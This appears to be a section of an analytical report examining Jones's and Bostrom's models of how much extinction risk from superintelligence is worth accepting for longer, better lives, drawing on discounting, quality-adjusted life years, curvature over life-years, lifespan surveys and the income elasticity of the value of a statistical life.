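For people alive now, less discounting always raises the cutoff because it makes a long life more attractive, but in Jones's model it can raise or lower the cutoff. He lowers the discount rate minus the birth rate from 1% to −0.45%, and assumes that AI brings infinite consumption at once. With γ = 2, the cutoff falls from 7.1% to 3.1% if mortality stays the same, but rises from 30.4% to 91.2% if AI also halves mortality. With the higher curvature of γ = 3, the cutoff still reaches 91.0% when AI halves mortality.

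The formula for welfare per person alive today, 7 ÷ r − 1 ÷ (r + g), shows why. Here r is the discount rate minus the birth rate plus the mortality hazard. With a hazard of 1%, r is now 0.55%.

- Without AI: 7 ÷ 0.0055 − 1 ÷ 0.0255 = 1,272.7 − 39.2 = 1,233.5.
- With AI and the same mortality: 7 ÷ 0.0055 = 1,272.7.
- With AI and half the mortality: 7 ÷ 0.0005 = 14,000.

In the case without longer lives, AI adds only the 39.2. Ordinary growth would eventually make everyone rich, so infinite consumption only brings that wealth sooner. This gain is small compared with the value of the long future that extinction would destroy. The cutoff is 1 − 1,233.5 ÷ 1,272.7, or 3.1%.

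Halving mortality lowers r by half a percentage point. If r starts at 2%, it falls to 1.5% and welfare rises by about a third. If r starts at 0.55%, it falls to 0.05%, which multiplies welfare by eleven. The result depends heavily on how close r comes to zero. If Jones had set the discount rate minus the birth rate at 0%, the cutoff would have been 52%, and at −0.49%, 98% (own calculation).

Jones explains the result by saying that welfare with AI goes to infinity as r approaches zero, while welfare without AI stays finite. The population with AI grows without limit because his birth rate stays fixed when mortality falls. Suppose births and deaths both start at 1% a year, so the population is steady. With AI, deaths fall to 0.5% and the population grows by 0.5% a year forever. Half of the 14,000 comes from more than 1,386 years from now, when the population would be over 1,000 times today's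 size (own calculation).

Other assumptions about births change the cutoff greatly. All calculations in the table keep γ = 2 and start from the same steady population. The first column uses the assumptions behind Jones's 29% result, with 10% growth under AI. The second uses his lower discount rate and infinite consumption. Only the first row comes from Jones, and the other rows are this report's calculations.

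| Assumption | Cutoff, original rate | Cutoff, lower rate |
|---|---|---|
| Birth rate per person stays the same (Jones) | 29.0% | 91.2% |
| Number of births each year stays the same | 21.0% | 34.3% |
| Births fall so that the population is the same as without AI | 4.9% | 3.1% |
| Only people alive now count | 21.6% | 36.5% |

The cutoffs in the third row are the same as they would be if AI did not lengthen lives. Jones's planner adds up the wellbeing of everyone alive in each year, and counts a year the same whether an old person or a new one lives it. Longer lives therefore help only by increasing the number of people alive.

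Jones says permanent population growth is not important, and points to his example with a fixed number of births each year. But that example supports a cutoff of up to 50%, not 91%. The difference comes from generations that exist only because the birth rate never falls.

Birth rates have fallen almost everywhere as people have become richer and longer-lived, so a constant birth rate is the least plausible assumption in the table. The last row doesn't depend on future birth rates because it excludes everyone not yet born. In that row, halving mortality has substantial value at either discount rate, because the added years go to people who would otherwise have died.

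## Adjusting the added years for quality

Discounting gives added years less weight because they come later. The value of a year also depends on its quality. Twenty more years with dementia are worth less than twenty years of youth, and a year in a much better world might be worth more than a year now. Bostrom accounts for this by multiplying years by quality weights, an idea he takes from the quality-adjusted life year (QALY).

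### How researchers weigh a year of health

QALY weights come from asking people what they would give up for full health. In a time trade-off, people say how many years in full health would be as good as ten years with some condition. If the answer is seven, the weight is 0.7. In a standard gamble, people choose between living with the condition for certain and having a treatment that either restores full health or kills them at once. If they would accept up to a 30% risk of death, the weight is also 0.7. Bostrom's launch decision has the same form as the standard gamble, except that everyone takes the gamble together.

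People differ a great deal in how they value years in imperfect health. *Trading years for perfect health* (Ayalon and King-Kallimanis, 2010) found that older Americans in a national sample equated ten years in imperfect health with an average of 6.86 years in perfect health, a weight of 0.69. The standard deviation was 3.46 years, about half the average. *Health values of the seriously ill* found an average weight of 0.73, again with a wide spread, among 1,438 hospital patients with a projected 50% chance of dying within six months.

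Quality weights can reverse the ranking of two treatments. Suppose one adds ten years at a weight of 0.4 and another adds five years at 0.9. At $250,000 per unweighted life-year, the first is worth $2.5 million and the second $1.25 million. But the first adds only 4 QALYs, while the second adds 4.5. If a $10 million VSL covers 40 years at the average American weight of 0.83, each QALY is worth about $300,000, so the first treatment is worth $1.2 million and the second $1.35 million (own calculation).

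Adding up QALYs assumes that the health trade-offs people make don't depend on their income. Bleichrodt and Quiggin show that if someone on $20,000 a year would rather live with mild asthma than risk a treatment that might make it severe, this assumption requires them to make the same choice at any other income. Nobody knows whether the assumption would hold in an economy that AI had made many times richer. Hammitt cites evidence that people will pay less for each QALY as the gain grows, and that how much they will pay can depend on whether the gain comes from better health or longer life.

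### Healthier years or merely more of them

Scott, Ellison and Sinclair (2021), in *The economic value of targeting aging*, put money values on both longer life and better health. They modelled an American who chooses how much to work, spend and save over a lifetime, and set the average VSL between ages 25 and 65 at $11.5 million. Life expectancy at birth in the model is 78.9 years, equivalent to 68.5 years in full health. They then calculated what people would pay for three kinds of improvement, each named after a fictional character. In the Struldbrugg case, people live longer but keep getting frailer. In the Dorian Gray case, they stay healthier but die at the usual age. In the Peter Pan case, they age more slowly, which improves both health and survival.

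| First one-year gain | Value at birth | Value at 40 | Value at 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer life, same decline in health (Struldbrugg) | $96,500 | $199,400 | $288,100 |
| Better health, same length of life (Dorian Gray) | $216,300 | $429,700 | $653,800 |
| Slower ageing (Peter Pan) | $178,700 | $333,900 | $380,200 |

The Dorian Gray row gives the value of one extra healthy year, which can consist of small improvements over many years. That healthy year is worth more than twice as much as an extra year of life at each of these ages. The Struldbrugg's extra year mostly comes late and in poor health. It also costs money, because people who live longer have to spread their resources over more years, while people who are only healthier don't.

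Health matters more as lives get longer. For a 40-year-old, the thirtieth extra year is worth $74,300 if health declines at the usual pace and $189,600 if ageing slows. These values are 63% and 43% lower, respectively, than that of the first extra year in each case. A model that gives every added year the same value, as Bostrom's simplest rule does, therefore depends on AI slowing ageing as well as preventing deaths.

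Scott and colleagues value a slowdown in ageing at $37.6 trillion for the United States, including people not yet born, if it adds one year to life expectancy, and at $366.8 trillion if it adds ten. The larger sum is equivalent to about a third of 2019 GDP every year. These totals are hard to reconcile with the individual values. People alive in 2017 account for $29.7 trillion of the one-year figure. But multiplying even the lowest value in the Peter Pan row, $178,700, by 325 million Americans gives $58 trillion (own calculation). People who are already old might gain less than a year from the slowdown, which could explain part of the gap.

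The estimated value also depends on how quickly the improvement arrives. An earlier study valued a slowdown in ageing that added 2.2 years at $7.1 trillion for Americans over 51. After adjusting for differences in the VSL, the discount rate and the ages covered, Scott and colleagues still get $21 trillion for a two-year gain, and attribute the rest of the difference to their assumption that the whole improvement arrives at once. Their comparison between kinds of gain is more reliable than their totals, because the model's calibration heavily affects the dollar values but not the relative ones. *International gains to achieving healthy longevity*, a later study of several countries by Scott, Ashwin and colleagues, estimates that one more year of life expectancy from slower ageing is worth 4% to 5% of GDP annually. The equivalent figure from the 2021 study is about 3.4% (own calculation).

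### What quality does to the launch rule

The undiscounted launch rule includes the ratio of quality of life before a launch, q₀, to quality of life after a successful one, q₁. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives results for life after launch that is equally good, twice as good and ten times as good as life before it. The second row of the table adds the case in which AI raises the average American quality-of-life weight from 0.83 to 1, which is full health (own calculation).

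| Quality of life after a launch | Cutoff, 60 years left | Cutoff, 1,400 years left |
|---|---|---|
| Same as now | 33.3% | 97.1% |
| Full health for everyone (1.2 times) | 44.7% | 97.6% |
| Twice as good | 66.7% | 98.6% |
| Ten times as good | 93.3% | 99.7% |

Doubling quality raises the cutoff by 33 percentage points when AI extends people's remaining life by 20 years, to 60, but by only 1.4 points when they would have 1,400 years left. In both cases, doubling quality halves the gap between the cutoff and 100%, which equals the value of the life people already have as a share of the value of life after a successful launch. Before quality is doubled, that share is two-thirds with 60 years left and below 3% with 1,400, so halving it moves the cutoff much less in the second case.

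Lower quality likewise matters when it affects the added years more than the first 40. If AI added 20 years at a quality weight of 0.4 and left the first 40 at 0.83, the cutoff would fall from 33% to 19% (own calculation).

Some people might also dislike life after superintelligence even in perfect health. A reader commenting on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* wrote that many religious and conservative people would find such a change to society repellent, perhaps almost as repellent as the end of humanity. For someone who thought life afterwards only 80% as good, the cutoff for a 20-year gain would be 17%. If they thought it less than two-thirds as good, the launch would not be worth any risk. With 1,400 years, someone who thought it 80% as good would have a cutoff of 96% (own calculation).

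### Why better lives can make impatient people hurry

Discounting lengthens the wait for a launch unless life afterwards would be sufficiently better than life now. With both quality and discounting in the timing model, people should launch once the risk has fallen to

[(m₀ + ρ) − (q₀ ÷ q₁) × (m₁ + ρ)] ÷ (m₀ + ρ + r).

The table applies this to a starting risk of 50% that falls by 10% a year. The figures of 9.4, 11.3 and 6.7 years are Bostrom's, and the others are this report's own calculations.

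| Quality after launch | Best delay, no discounting | Best delay, 3% discounting | Risk at launch, 3% discounting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as now | 9.4 years | 11.3 years | 15.1% |
| Twice as good | 9.2 years | 6.7 years | 24.7% |
| Ten times as good | 9.1 years | 4.1 years | 32.4% |
| Unlimited | 9.1 years | 3.6 years | 34.3% |

Without discounting, a person who survives the wait loses nothing, because the 1,400 better years still follow in full. The only drawback of waiting is the risk of dying first, so quality hardly affects the best launch date. With discounting, each year of waiting also reduces the present value of the better life. Discounting makes a long life less valuable too, which is a reason to wait for a safer launch, but if the improvement in quality is large enough, the loss from postponing it outweighs that reason.

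Even if the added years were of unlimited quality, launching at once would not be best. People have to survive the launch to enjoy those years, and in this example the risk falls faster during a 3.6-year wait than deaths and impatience reduce the value of the added years.

Discounting brings the launch forward only if q₁ ÷ q₀ is greater than 1 + (m₀ − m₁) ÷ r. Life after the launch has to be at least 1.23 times as good as life before it with 10% safety progress a year, and 3.4 times as good with 1% progress (own calculation). Restoring everyone to full health would make life only 1.2 times as good, so health alone would not be enough in either case.

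### Could life be twice as good?

Bostrom's factors of 2 and 10 are scenarios, and he does not derive them from data. They can't come from ordinary QALY weights, which stop at 1, so anyone who uses them must be counting something other than health, such as wealth or happiness.

Greater wealth could also raise the quality of a year, but with γ = 2 Jones's upper limit is a factor of 7 ÷ 6. Multiplying this by the 1.2 for full health gives 1.4, which puts the cutoff for a 20-year gain at 53%. With γ = 1, wealth alone could double the quality of a year, but consumption would have to rise 400-fold (own calculation).

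Researchers could test the larger multipliers with the methods used for health. If life after superintelligence would be twice as good, a person with 40 years left should be willing to give up 20 of them to spend the other 20 in that world. They should also be willing to toss a coin between moving there for 40 years and dying immediately. If life there would be ten times as good, they should accept a 90% chance of death. Surveys could include these choices, but respondents would have to imagine a world nobody has seen. Dangerous migration might be better evidence, since some migrants knowingly risk death for a better life, but they usually hope to help their families too.

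Surveys of life satisfaction offer little support for a large factor. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel to predict the average score on the Gallup World Poll's ladder, on which people rate their lives from 0 (worst possible) to 10 (best possible). The world average was 5.44 in 2025 and has barely moved in over a decade. Most groups' median forecasts for 2040 were about 5.5 to 5.6 whether AI progress was slow or rapid, and none was above 6.1. Panellists pointed out that the 2008 financial crisis, Covid-19 and recent inflation had hardly changed the average. Some doubted that AI's wealth would be widely shared, or feared a "crisis in human purpose".

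If quality of life were proportional to the ladder score, a rise from 5.44 to 5.6 would make life 3% better, and even a 10 for everyone would make it only 1.84 times as good. But zero on the ladder means the worst possible life, and people may consider some lives above zero no better than death. If a 2 were as bad as death, a rise to 5.6 would make life 5% better, and a 10 would be 2.3 times as good as today's average (own calculation). The size of the improvement therefore depends on which score is as bad as death, which the survey doesn't establish.

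The ladder could also miss real gains. People probably judge their lives against what they think is possible, so if AI cured most diseases, the best life they could imagine would improve too, and their scores might stay the same. The ladder ignores how long people live. In any one survey, someone who would score 5 for 150 years counts the same as someone who would score 5 for 75.

The same panel's other forecasts suggest that people might value AI in ways the ladder doesn't measure. The median expert expected that, with rapid progress, American chatbot users in 2030 would require an average of $1,500 a month, or $18,000 a year, to give up AI. At $250,000 per life-year, that would make each year about 7% better and raise the cutoff for a 20-year gain from 33% to 38% (own calculation). A few heavy users pull the average up, so the typical gain would be smaller. Neither this forecast nor the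 ladder forecast describes the world after superintelligence, but both imply much less than a doubling in quality.

### What very old patients would give up

*Health values of hospitalized patients 80 years or older* (Tsevat, Dawson and colleagues, 1998) examined how much remaining life these patients would exchange for better health. According to Bostrom's summary, more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in return for excellent health. Relatives and others who made decisions for them underestimated this reluctance. A year later, the surviving patients were even less willing to give up time for better health.

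Bostrom uses the study to argue that old people value more life even when their health is bad. The study supports this, but it is also evidence against a large quality factor. Someone who would give up at most one month in twelve for excellent health weights their present health at 0.92 or more, so excellent health would make their life at most 1.09 times as good. Patients might trade differently if they had decades left. When Ayalon and King-Kallimanis studied older Americans considering a ten-year period, they were willing to give up a much larger share, about three years on average.

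In the Los Angeles Times article *Long Life Rates Over Health, Aged Say*, Tsevat attributed this to adaptation, since people often come to accept conditions they once thought unbearable. He and his colleagues had earlier found that many patients with HIV or AIDS would not trade time for better health either, and that their answers stayed stable as the disease progressed. Weights based on healthy people's guesses about illness may therefore be too low.

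### The disability objection

Disability-rights advocates object that QALYs treat disabled people's lives as worth less. If a year lived with a particular disability counts as 0.5 QALYs, saving someone who has that disability produces half as many QALYs as saving a non-disabled person with the same life expectancy. A health service that maximises QALYs would save the non-disabled person first.

The objection also applies to AI risk. Suppose two people each have 40 years left, one in full health and one in health weighted at 0.5, and a successful launch would give each of them 60 years in full health. Extinction would cost the first person 40 QALYs and the second 20. The launch rule therefore sets a cutoff of 33% for the first and 67% for the second (own calculation). *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* makes the general point that the worse off "have less to lose and more to gain" from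 a launch.

Bostrom means this as a claim about people's own interests, and some people in severe pain would surely agree with it. But a planner who applies average weights to everyone will also accept more risk on behalf of disabled people who value their lives as highly as anyone else does. Tsevat and colleagues' findings on surrogates suggest this mistake is common. Using weights from people who live with a condition would reduce the error, but would not satisfy critics who think the quality of someone's life should never affect their claim to be saved.

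Bleichrodt and Quiggin identify a similar problem with income. Because health multiplies the benefit of consumption in their model, improving a rich person's health produces more welfare than improving a poor person's health by the same amount. They call this result ethically troubling, but find that QALYs are consistent with standard welfare economics only if it holds.

In the person trade-off, a proposed alternative, people choose between groups of patients instead of imagining themselves ill. They might say how many people a programme would have to cure of deafness to be as valuable as one that saves ten lives. Their answers can reflect a belief that everyone has an equal claim to be saved, which the time trade-off and the standard gamble leave out.

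Another alternative, the equal value of life-years gained, gives every added year of life the same weight whatever the person's health. It separately counts health improvements during the years the person would have lived anyway. For the disabled person in the example, extinction counts as a loss of 40 years, the same as for anyone else. Success brings 20 extra years of life and better health worth another 20 years, so the cutoff falls from 67% to 50% (own calculation). The method has a serious drawback for judging longer lives, because it values an added year of extreme frailty as much as an added year of youth.

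## Whether people value centuries of life as they value small risk reductions

Quality weights give more weight to better years, but they value equally good years the same whether someone has 40 of them or 1,400. The evidence comes from choices with much smaller stakes, because a value of a statistical life (VSL) reflects tiny changes in risk within an ordinary lifespan. At $250,000 per life-year, the 1,360 years that Bostrom's successful launch adds would be worth $340 million to each person.

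### From small risks to large changes

Someone who would pay $200 for one more day of holiday would not pay $200,000 for a thousand more days. They would run out of money, and they would want to go home long before the end. The price a buyer would pay for one extra unit applies to each unit of a large quantity only if the buyer can still afford it and still wants more.

The VSL doesn't extend to large risks because people's budgets are limited. A person who pays $1,000 to remove a 1-in-10,000 risk of death would, at the same rate, pay $5 million to remove a 50% risk, but few people have $5 million. In *Valuing Life as an Asset, as a Statistic, and at Gunpoint*, Hugonnier, Pelgrin and St-Amour (2021) used a single model to estimate both the VSL and the "gunpoint value", the most a person would pay to escape certain death. They estimated the VSL at $4.98 million and the gunpoint value at $251,000,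 about a twentieth as much.

That gap is only a limited problem for the AI models. Jones uses the VSL to infer how much wellbeing people get from life, then counts that wellbeing as lost in extinction. The calculation doesn't depend on what anyone would pay to avoid certain death. This step is sound in the standard theory of choice under risk, where a 10% chance of death is 1,000 times as bad as a 1-in-10,000 chance, even if nobody could pay 1,000 times as much to avoid it. Bostrom's launch rule is unaffected because the price put on life cancels out.

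It is harder to know whether people would still want more life after centuries of it. The value of a statistical life (VSL) can't be used to estimate what a 900th year of life is worth, because no worker who takes a dangerous job is risking a 900th year.

### Curvature over life-years

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom considers a coin flip that doubles a person's remaining life on heads and kills them immediately on tails. He thinks few people would accept it, and that many would still refuse if heads also brought $10,000 or an extra year of life. If every year of life had the same value, the original flip would be a fair bet and either bonus would make it a good one. People who refuse even with a bonus seem to value the added years less than the years they already expect to live.

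Bostrom's remedy is curvature over life-years, which works like curvature over consumption. The benefit of T more years is proportional to T¹⁻ᵞ, where γ now describes how fast the value of extra years shrinks. With γ = 0, doubling the years doubles the benefit. With γ = 0.26, Bostrom's main value, doubling the years multiplies the benefit by 1.67, and 35 times as many years are worth about 14 times as much. Without discounting, launching now beats never launching if the risk is below

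1 − (40 ÷ 1,400)¹⁻ᵞ.

The table shows this cutoff, the cutoff for a 20-year gain, and the largest risk of immediate death that someone with the same curvature would accept to double their remaining life (own calculation).

| Curvature over life-years | Risk accepted to double remaining life | Cutoff, 60 years | Cutoff, 1,400 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 33% | 97% |
| 0.15 (Bostrom's low value) | 45% | 29% | 95% |
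| 0.26 (Bostrom's main value) | 40% | 26% | 93% |
| 0.35 (Bostrom's high value) | 36% | 23% | 90% |
| 0.8 | 13% | 8% | 51% |

The curvatures in Bostrom's range barely change the cutoff for very long lives, but a curvature of 0.8 nearly halves it, because 1,400 years are then worth only about twice as much as 40.

Readers can use the second column to find themselves in the table. Someone who would accept at most a 10% risk of death to double their remaining life has a curvature of about 0.85 and a cutoff of 42%. Häggström guessed that the average person would refuse even a 1% risk in return for living to 1,000. If he is right, the average person has a curvature of about 0.997 and a cutoff for 1,400 years that is also about 1% (own calculation).

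Curvature also delays the best launch date. With a starting risk of 50% that falls by 10% a year, and no discounting, a curvature of 0.26 lengthens the wait from 9.4 years to a little under 12 and lowers the risk at launch from 18.6% to just under 15%, while a curvature of 0.8 lengthens the wait to about 19 years and lowers the risk to 7% (own calculation). Bostrom's results, which also include discounting and a doubled quality of life, follow the same pattern.

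### Can the estimates stretch to 1,400 years?

Bostrom takes his values from health studies that fit the same formula to people's choices. He reports that their estimates of the exponent, 1 − γ, typically fall between 0.65 and 0.85.

The figure of 0.65 comes from *A Test of the Predictive Validity of Non-linear QALY Models*, by Abellán Perpiñán, Pinto Prades and colleagues. They asked 977 people in Spain to make time trade-offs between full health and ten years in various states of ill health. Another 300 people chose between different mixtures of good and bad health over one year, each followed by nine healthy years. The researchers then looked for the curve that best predicted the second group's answers from the first group's. The predictions were significantly wrong for 34 of 41 health states when every year had equal weight, and for nine when the exponent was 0.65.

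This is good evidence that people give less weight to later years in a ten-year span, but a life of 1,400 years is 140 times as long, and Abellán Perpiñán and colleagues call for tests over longer periods. Their questions also involved no gambles, so the curve does not measure the dislike of risk that might make someone refuse Bostrom's coin flip. A launch is a gamble, so people may be more cautious about it than a curvature of 0.35 implies.

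The Spanish answers reflect both impatience and the declining value of extra years, and the researchers could not separate the two. Applying both a discount rate and a curvature from such a study may therefore count impatience twice. At a 3% discount rate, Bostrom's cutoff is 44%, and adding a curvature of 0.26 lowers it to 35% (own calculation), probably in part because of this double counting.

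Craig, Rand and colleagues, in *Quality-Adjusted Life-Years without Constant Proportionality*, found stronger curvature in a larger online survey. Each of their 5,367 respondents made 30 to 40 choices between a longer life with health problems and a shorter one without. The best-fitting exponent was 0.415, a curvature of 0.585, which gives a cutoff of 77% for 1,400 years (own calculation). The exponent ranged from 0.403 when the questions gave lifespans in days to 0.654 when they used years. A stable preference about length of life should not depend on the unit, so the estimates partly reflect how people respond to numbers.

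The shape of the curve matters even more than its measured steepness, because two curves that imply the same choice between 10 and 20 years can imply very different choices about centuries. In Bostrom's formula, the value of an extra year falls ever more slowly, and a long enough life can justify any risk short of certain death. In an exponential curve, the main alternative, each extra year is worth a fixed percentage less than the one before, so the total value of a life has an upper limit. If that percentage is about 4%, someone with this curve would accept up to a 40% risk of death to have 20 years instead of 10, as would someone with Bostrom's curve. For 1,400 years instead of 40, the highest acceptable risk is 93% on Bostrom's curve and 20% on the exponential one (own calculation).

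Abellán Perpiñán and colleagues found that Bostrom's type of curve predicted people's answers better than an exponential one, but their study covered only ten years. Bostrom also tried an exponential curve and got broadly similar launch dates. He set its steepness to match his main curve at about 65 discounted years, roughly the size of the prize. At ten years, this exponential curve has a curvature of only about 0.04. In this check, he therefore assumes moderate curvature at long durations, which is the point in doubt.

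The cutoff is higher if curvature applies to a person's whole life rather than only to the years from today. Bostrom's formula counts from today, although he illustrates curvature with whole lives, saying that ten more years matter more to a life of 30 years than to one of 1,390. On the whole-life view, a 33-year-old with 40 years left compares dying at 33, at 73 and at 1,433. The cutoff is then 95% with a curvature of 0.26, and 85% instead of 51% with a curvature of 0.8 (own calculation). It rises because the earliest years add most to a life, and this person has already lived them.

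The health studies are therefore a good reason to go below 97%, but they can't show how far below. Asking people directly about long lives might give a better estimate.

### How long people say they want to live

Most Americans want to live longer than they can expect to, but not centuries longer. Pew Research Center asked 8,750 US adults what age they would like to reach (*On average, Americans want to live until they’re 91*, 2025). The average answer was 13 years above life expectancy at birth, and 29% wanted to reach 100. Only 7% wanted to live beyond 120, according to Good Faith Media's *Pew Study Examines Thoughts About Aging* (2025).

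How long people want to live varies greatly between countries. *How Long Would You Like to Live?*, a study of desired lifespans and mortality in Japan, cites a 2018 internet survey in which 1,500 Japanese people wanted to live to 77.1 on average. Japanese life expectancy was already higher, at 81 for men and 87 for women. In *The Global Longevity Survey* (2024), by the Oxford Longevity Project, researchers asked 14,000 adults in 25 countries whether they would want to live forever. Overall, 37.4% said yes and 37.4% said no. The share saying yes was 16.4% in Japan and 54.9% in India.

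Many respondents probably assume they would be frail in the extra years. In Pew Research Center's *Living to 120 and Beyond*, a 2013 survey of 2,012 US adults, 56% said they would refuse treatments that let them live to at least 120. The question was deliberately vague about how healthy they would be. In *Exclusive Survey Shows What Americans Would Give Up for a Longer Life* (McKeever, 2026), 64% of 1,000 US adults said they would accept a shorter life if it guaranteed freedom from physical and mental decline, and 61% said they would stop their biological age at a chosen year if they could.

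Promising people good health can greatly increase how long they want to live. In an online survey published in 2016, researchers offered 1,000 people a choice of living to 85, 120 or 150, or living indefinitely. When they promised a youthful body or a youthful mind but not both, 65% chose 85. When they promised both, only 20% chose 85, and 42% chose to live indefinitely. A follow-up with 1,500 people found a smaller effect, with 74% wanting to reach 120 or more if their health was guaranteed and 57% if it was not.

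Yet Public Policy Polling's *National Survey Results* (2025) suggest that few US voters want to live for centuries. The firm asked 755 registered voters how long they would want to live if they and their loved ones stayed in good health. Only 17% said more than 100 years, and 44% chose 90 or less.

The answer options probably explain much of the difference. The voters chose between bands of about ten years, with "over 100" at the top. The online survey had no option between 85 and 120, so anyone who wanted to live to 95 in good health had to choose one or the other. People may also have taken "good health" to mean good health for a 90-year-old, which is less attractive than lasting youth. People whose answers depend this much on the options probably have no firm view about living for centuries.

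The differences matter for the launch rule. Suppose years count fully up to a certain age and not at all after it. Bostrom's average person is about 33 and has 40 years left, which gives these cutoffs (own calculation):

| Age after which years count for nothing | Years added that count | Cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| 85 | 12 | 23% |
| 91 | 18 | 31% |
| 100 | 27 | 40% |
| 120 | 47 | 54% |
| 150 | 77 | 66% |
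| No limit | 1,360 | 97% |

People who say they want to live to 91 may still value a 92nd year, and they may change their minds as they approach the age they named. In Verasight's *More Americans pick 90 or older as the right age to die* (2026), a poll of 1,000 US adults, 50% of people aged 65 and over chose 90 or older, compared with 36% of those under 30.

Still, people say they would give up surprisingly little for extra years. McKeever reports what respondents would sacrifice for a safe treatment that added ten healthy years. A third would give up alcohol, 16% would delay retirement and 15% would give up their favourite food. Nearly a fifth would give up nothing. At $250,000 per life-year, those ten years would be worth $2.5 million before discounting. These answers are hypothetical, but they hardly support valuing 1,360 years at $340 million.

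### Fair innings and full lives

Some moral views limit the value or priority of extra years. The philosopher John Harris and the economist Alan Williams both discussed the "fair innings" argument, which holds that everyone has a claim to a normal lifespan and that people who would otherwise die before reaching it should have priority for treatment.

The fair innings argument is about fairness between people, and it allows later years to be valuable. Bostrom distinguishes it from what he calls the "full cup" view, on which about 70 years fill a life and later years add little for the person who lives them. *Collective Reflective Equilibrium, Algorithmic Bioethics and Complex Ethics* points out that Harris himself has argued for extending life as far as possible, even to immortality.

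On the fair innings view, a failed launch would be worst for children, who have had the fewest years, and this is a reason for caution. But Bostrom notes that a fair innings would grow if the normal lifespan grew, say to 500 years. Everyone who died shortly before a successful launch would then have missed most of their fair innings, which is a reason for speed. Whether the view favors caution or speed therefore depends on which lifespan its defenders count as normal.

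Bostrom also rejects the idea that people have a weaker claim simply because they have already lived longer. He imagines a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old with a genetic disease that will kill each of them at 30, and a single dose of a treatment that would let its recipient live to 50. He finds it implausible that the 10-year-old has the stronger claim, since both face the same total lifespan. On this reasoning, priority should go to people who would otherwise have short total lifespans. In rich countries, he suggests, that means people around 80, because the young can expect decades of medical progress. Giving these older people more weight favours an earlier launch.

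The full-cup view has a much larger effect on the launch rule. A 33-year-old with 40 years left will reach 70 anyway, so a launch adds no years that count, and the cutoff is zero. If life after the launch were twice as good, the cutoff would be 50% (own calculation). Bostrom accepts that this view would delay the best launch date considerably, because young people would have much to lose and old people would have little to gain.

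He replies that people who hold this view confuse age with the things that now come with it, such as illness, loneliness and dependence. If superintelligence restored people's youth, and their friends and families also lived on, he sees no reason why a year should lose its value because 70 others came before it. He also cites the study of hospital patients over 80 by Tsevat and colleagues.

The polls support him about the age of 70. Only 7% of Verasight's respondents thought the ideal age to die was below 75, although Verasight told them to consider quality as well as quantity of life. The polls give less support to the idea that health alone explains the limit. When Public Policy Polling promised good health to voters and their loved ones, 73% still chose 100 or less.

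A limit might also lie well above 100. *Collective Reflective Equilibrium, Algorithmic Bioethics and Complex Ethics* describes an unpublished survey in which 198 British people chose between imaginary worlds. Given a choice between 2 million people living to 100 and 64 million living to 75, 69% preferred the smaller, longer-lived population. This preference began to reverse at 150 years, and only 52% chose the smaller population when its members lived to 200. Respondents were judging whole societies, so their answers don't show how long they would want to live themselves.

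### When extra years become more valuable

Murphy and Topel (2006), in *The Value of Health and Longevity*, argue that health improvements can make further improvements more valuable, because someone saved from heart disease is more likely to be alive to benefit from a cure for cancer. They calculate that the fall in US mortality since 1970 raised the value of further health progress by about 18%.

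If a person's risk of dying is the same every year, cutting that risk from 2.5% to 2% raises life expectancy from 40 years to 50. Three further cuts of half a percentage point each add 17, 33 and 100 years.

This is compatible with curvature over life-years. Each cut is worth more than the last because it adds more years, even if each of those years is worth less. Even with a curvature of 0.8, the fourth cut is worth about four times as much as the first (own calculation). But the effect does not raise Bostrom's cutoff, because his 1,400 years already include the benefit of every cut.

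Extra years can also be worth more to the seriously ill, who can spend their savings faster. In the model that Bauer and colleagues use, treatment can be up to five times as valuable as prevention that adds the same amount of life. In an earlier summary of the work, they calculated that severe illness can raise a person's VSL by more than $1 million.

The same reasoning implies a lower value for very long lives. Bauer and colleagues point out that extending life is worth less to people in better health, because they have to make their money last. Someone expecting 1,400 more years could spend very little of their savings each year unless they kept working or AI made them much richer.

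Extra years of life are worth more to people with a guaranteed income. Bauer and colleagues estimate that Social Security, which pays retired Americans for as long as they live, added $10.6 trillion, or 11%, to the value of the gains in lifespan since 1940. In McKeever's survey, 63% of respondents worried about outliving their money, even though they were thinking of a retirement lasting decades rather than centuries.

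## How the value of life changes with income

People pay more for safety as they get richer, so a model in which AI multiplies incomes has to assume how fast the value of life rises with income. Economists measure this with the income elasticity of the value of a statistical life (VSL), the percentage change in the VSL when income changes by 1%. Jones sets this elasticity indirectly, through the curvature of his utility function. At his usual setting, the elasticity is about twice what most studies find.

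### The elasticity inside the curvature

In Jones's formula, a year of life is worth u(c) ÷ u′(c) dollars. A 1% rise in consumption makes the year itself slightly better, which raises u(c) by 1/v per cent, where v is the life-year ratio. It also makes each further dollar less useful, which lowers u′(c) by γ per cent. Both changes raise the dollar value of the year, so

elasticity = γ + 1/v.

When v is 6, 1/v is about 0.17, so the elasticity is about 1.2 for γ close to 1, 2.2 for γ = 2, and 3.2 for γ = 3. Doubling consumption multiplies the value of a life-year by 2.2, 4.3, and 8.5 respectively (own calculation).

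If the elasticity is above 1, the value of life grows faster than consumption, so v rises. If it is exactly 1, v stays at 6 however rich people become, and if it is below 1, v falls. Jones's cautious results depend on v rising, because they rest on the idea that rich people have too much to lose.

Studies estimate the elasticity of the VSL with respect to income, while the formula uses the elasticity of the value of a life-year with respect to consumption. The two are equal if people at every income level spend the same share of their income and have the same number of years left to live. Neither condition holds exactly, but the error is probably small compared with the differences between studies.

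### What the studies find

The lowest estimates come from surveys that compare richer and poorer respondents. *Is Survival a Luxury Good?* (Hammitt, Liu and Liu, 2022) cites several with elasticities between 0.1 and 0.6. The bottom of this range can't be a good guide to curvature, because with v at 6, an elasticity of 0.1 makes γ slightly negative, which would mean that an extra dollar does more good for the rich than for the poor. Surveys record income imprecisely, which usually lowers the estimated elasticity.

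A single wage study can't easily estimate the elasticity, because wages are the outcome being explained. Economists therefore use meta-analyses, which pool many studies and compare their results statistically. The six main models in the best-known meta-analysis, by Viscusi and Aldy (2003), gave elasticities of 0.46 to 0.60, according to Hammitt and Robinson's *The Income Elasticity of the Value per Statistical Life* (2011). Most of the evidence came from rich countries. In 2017, Viscusi and Masterman found elasticities of 0.5 to 0.7 for the United States and just above 1 for other countries.

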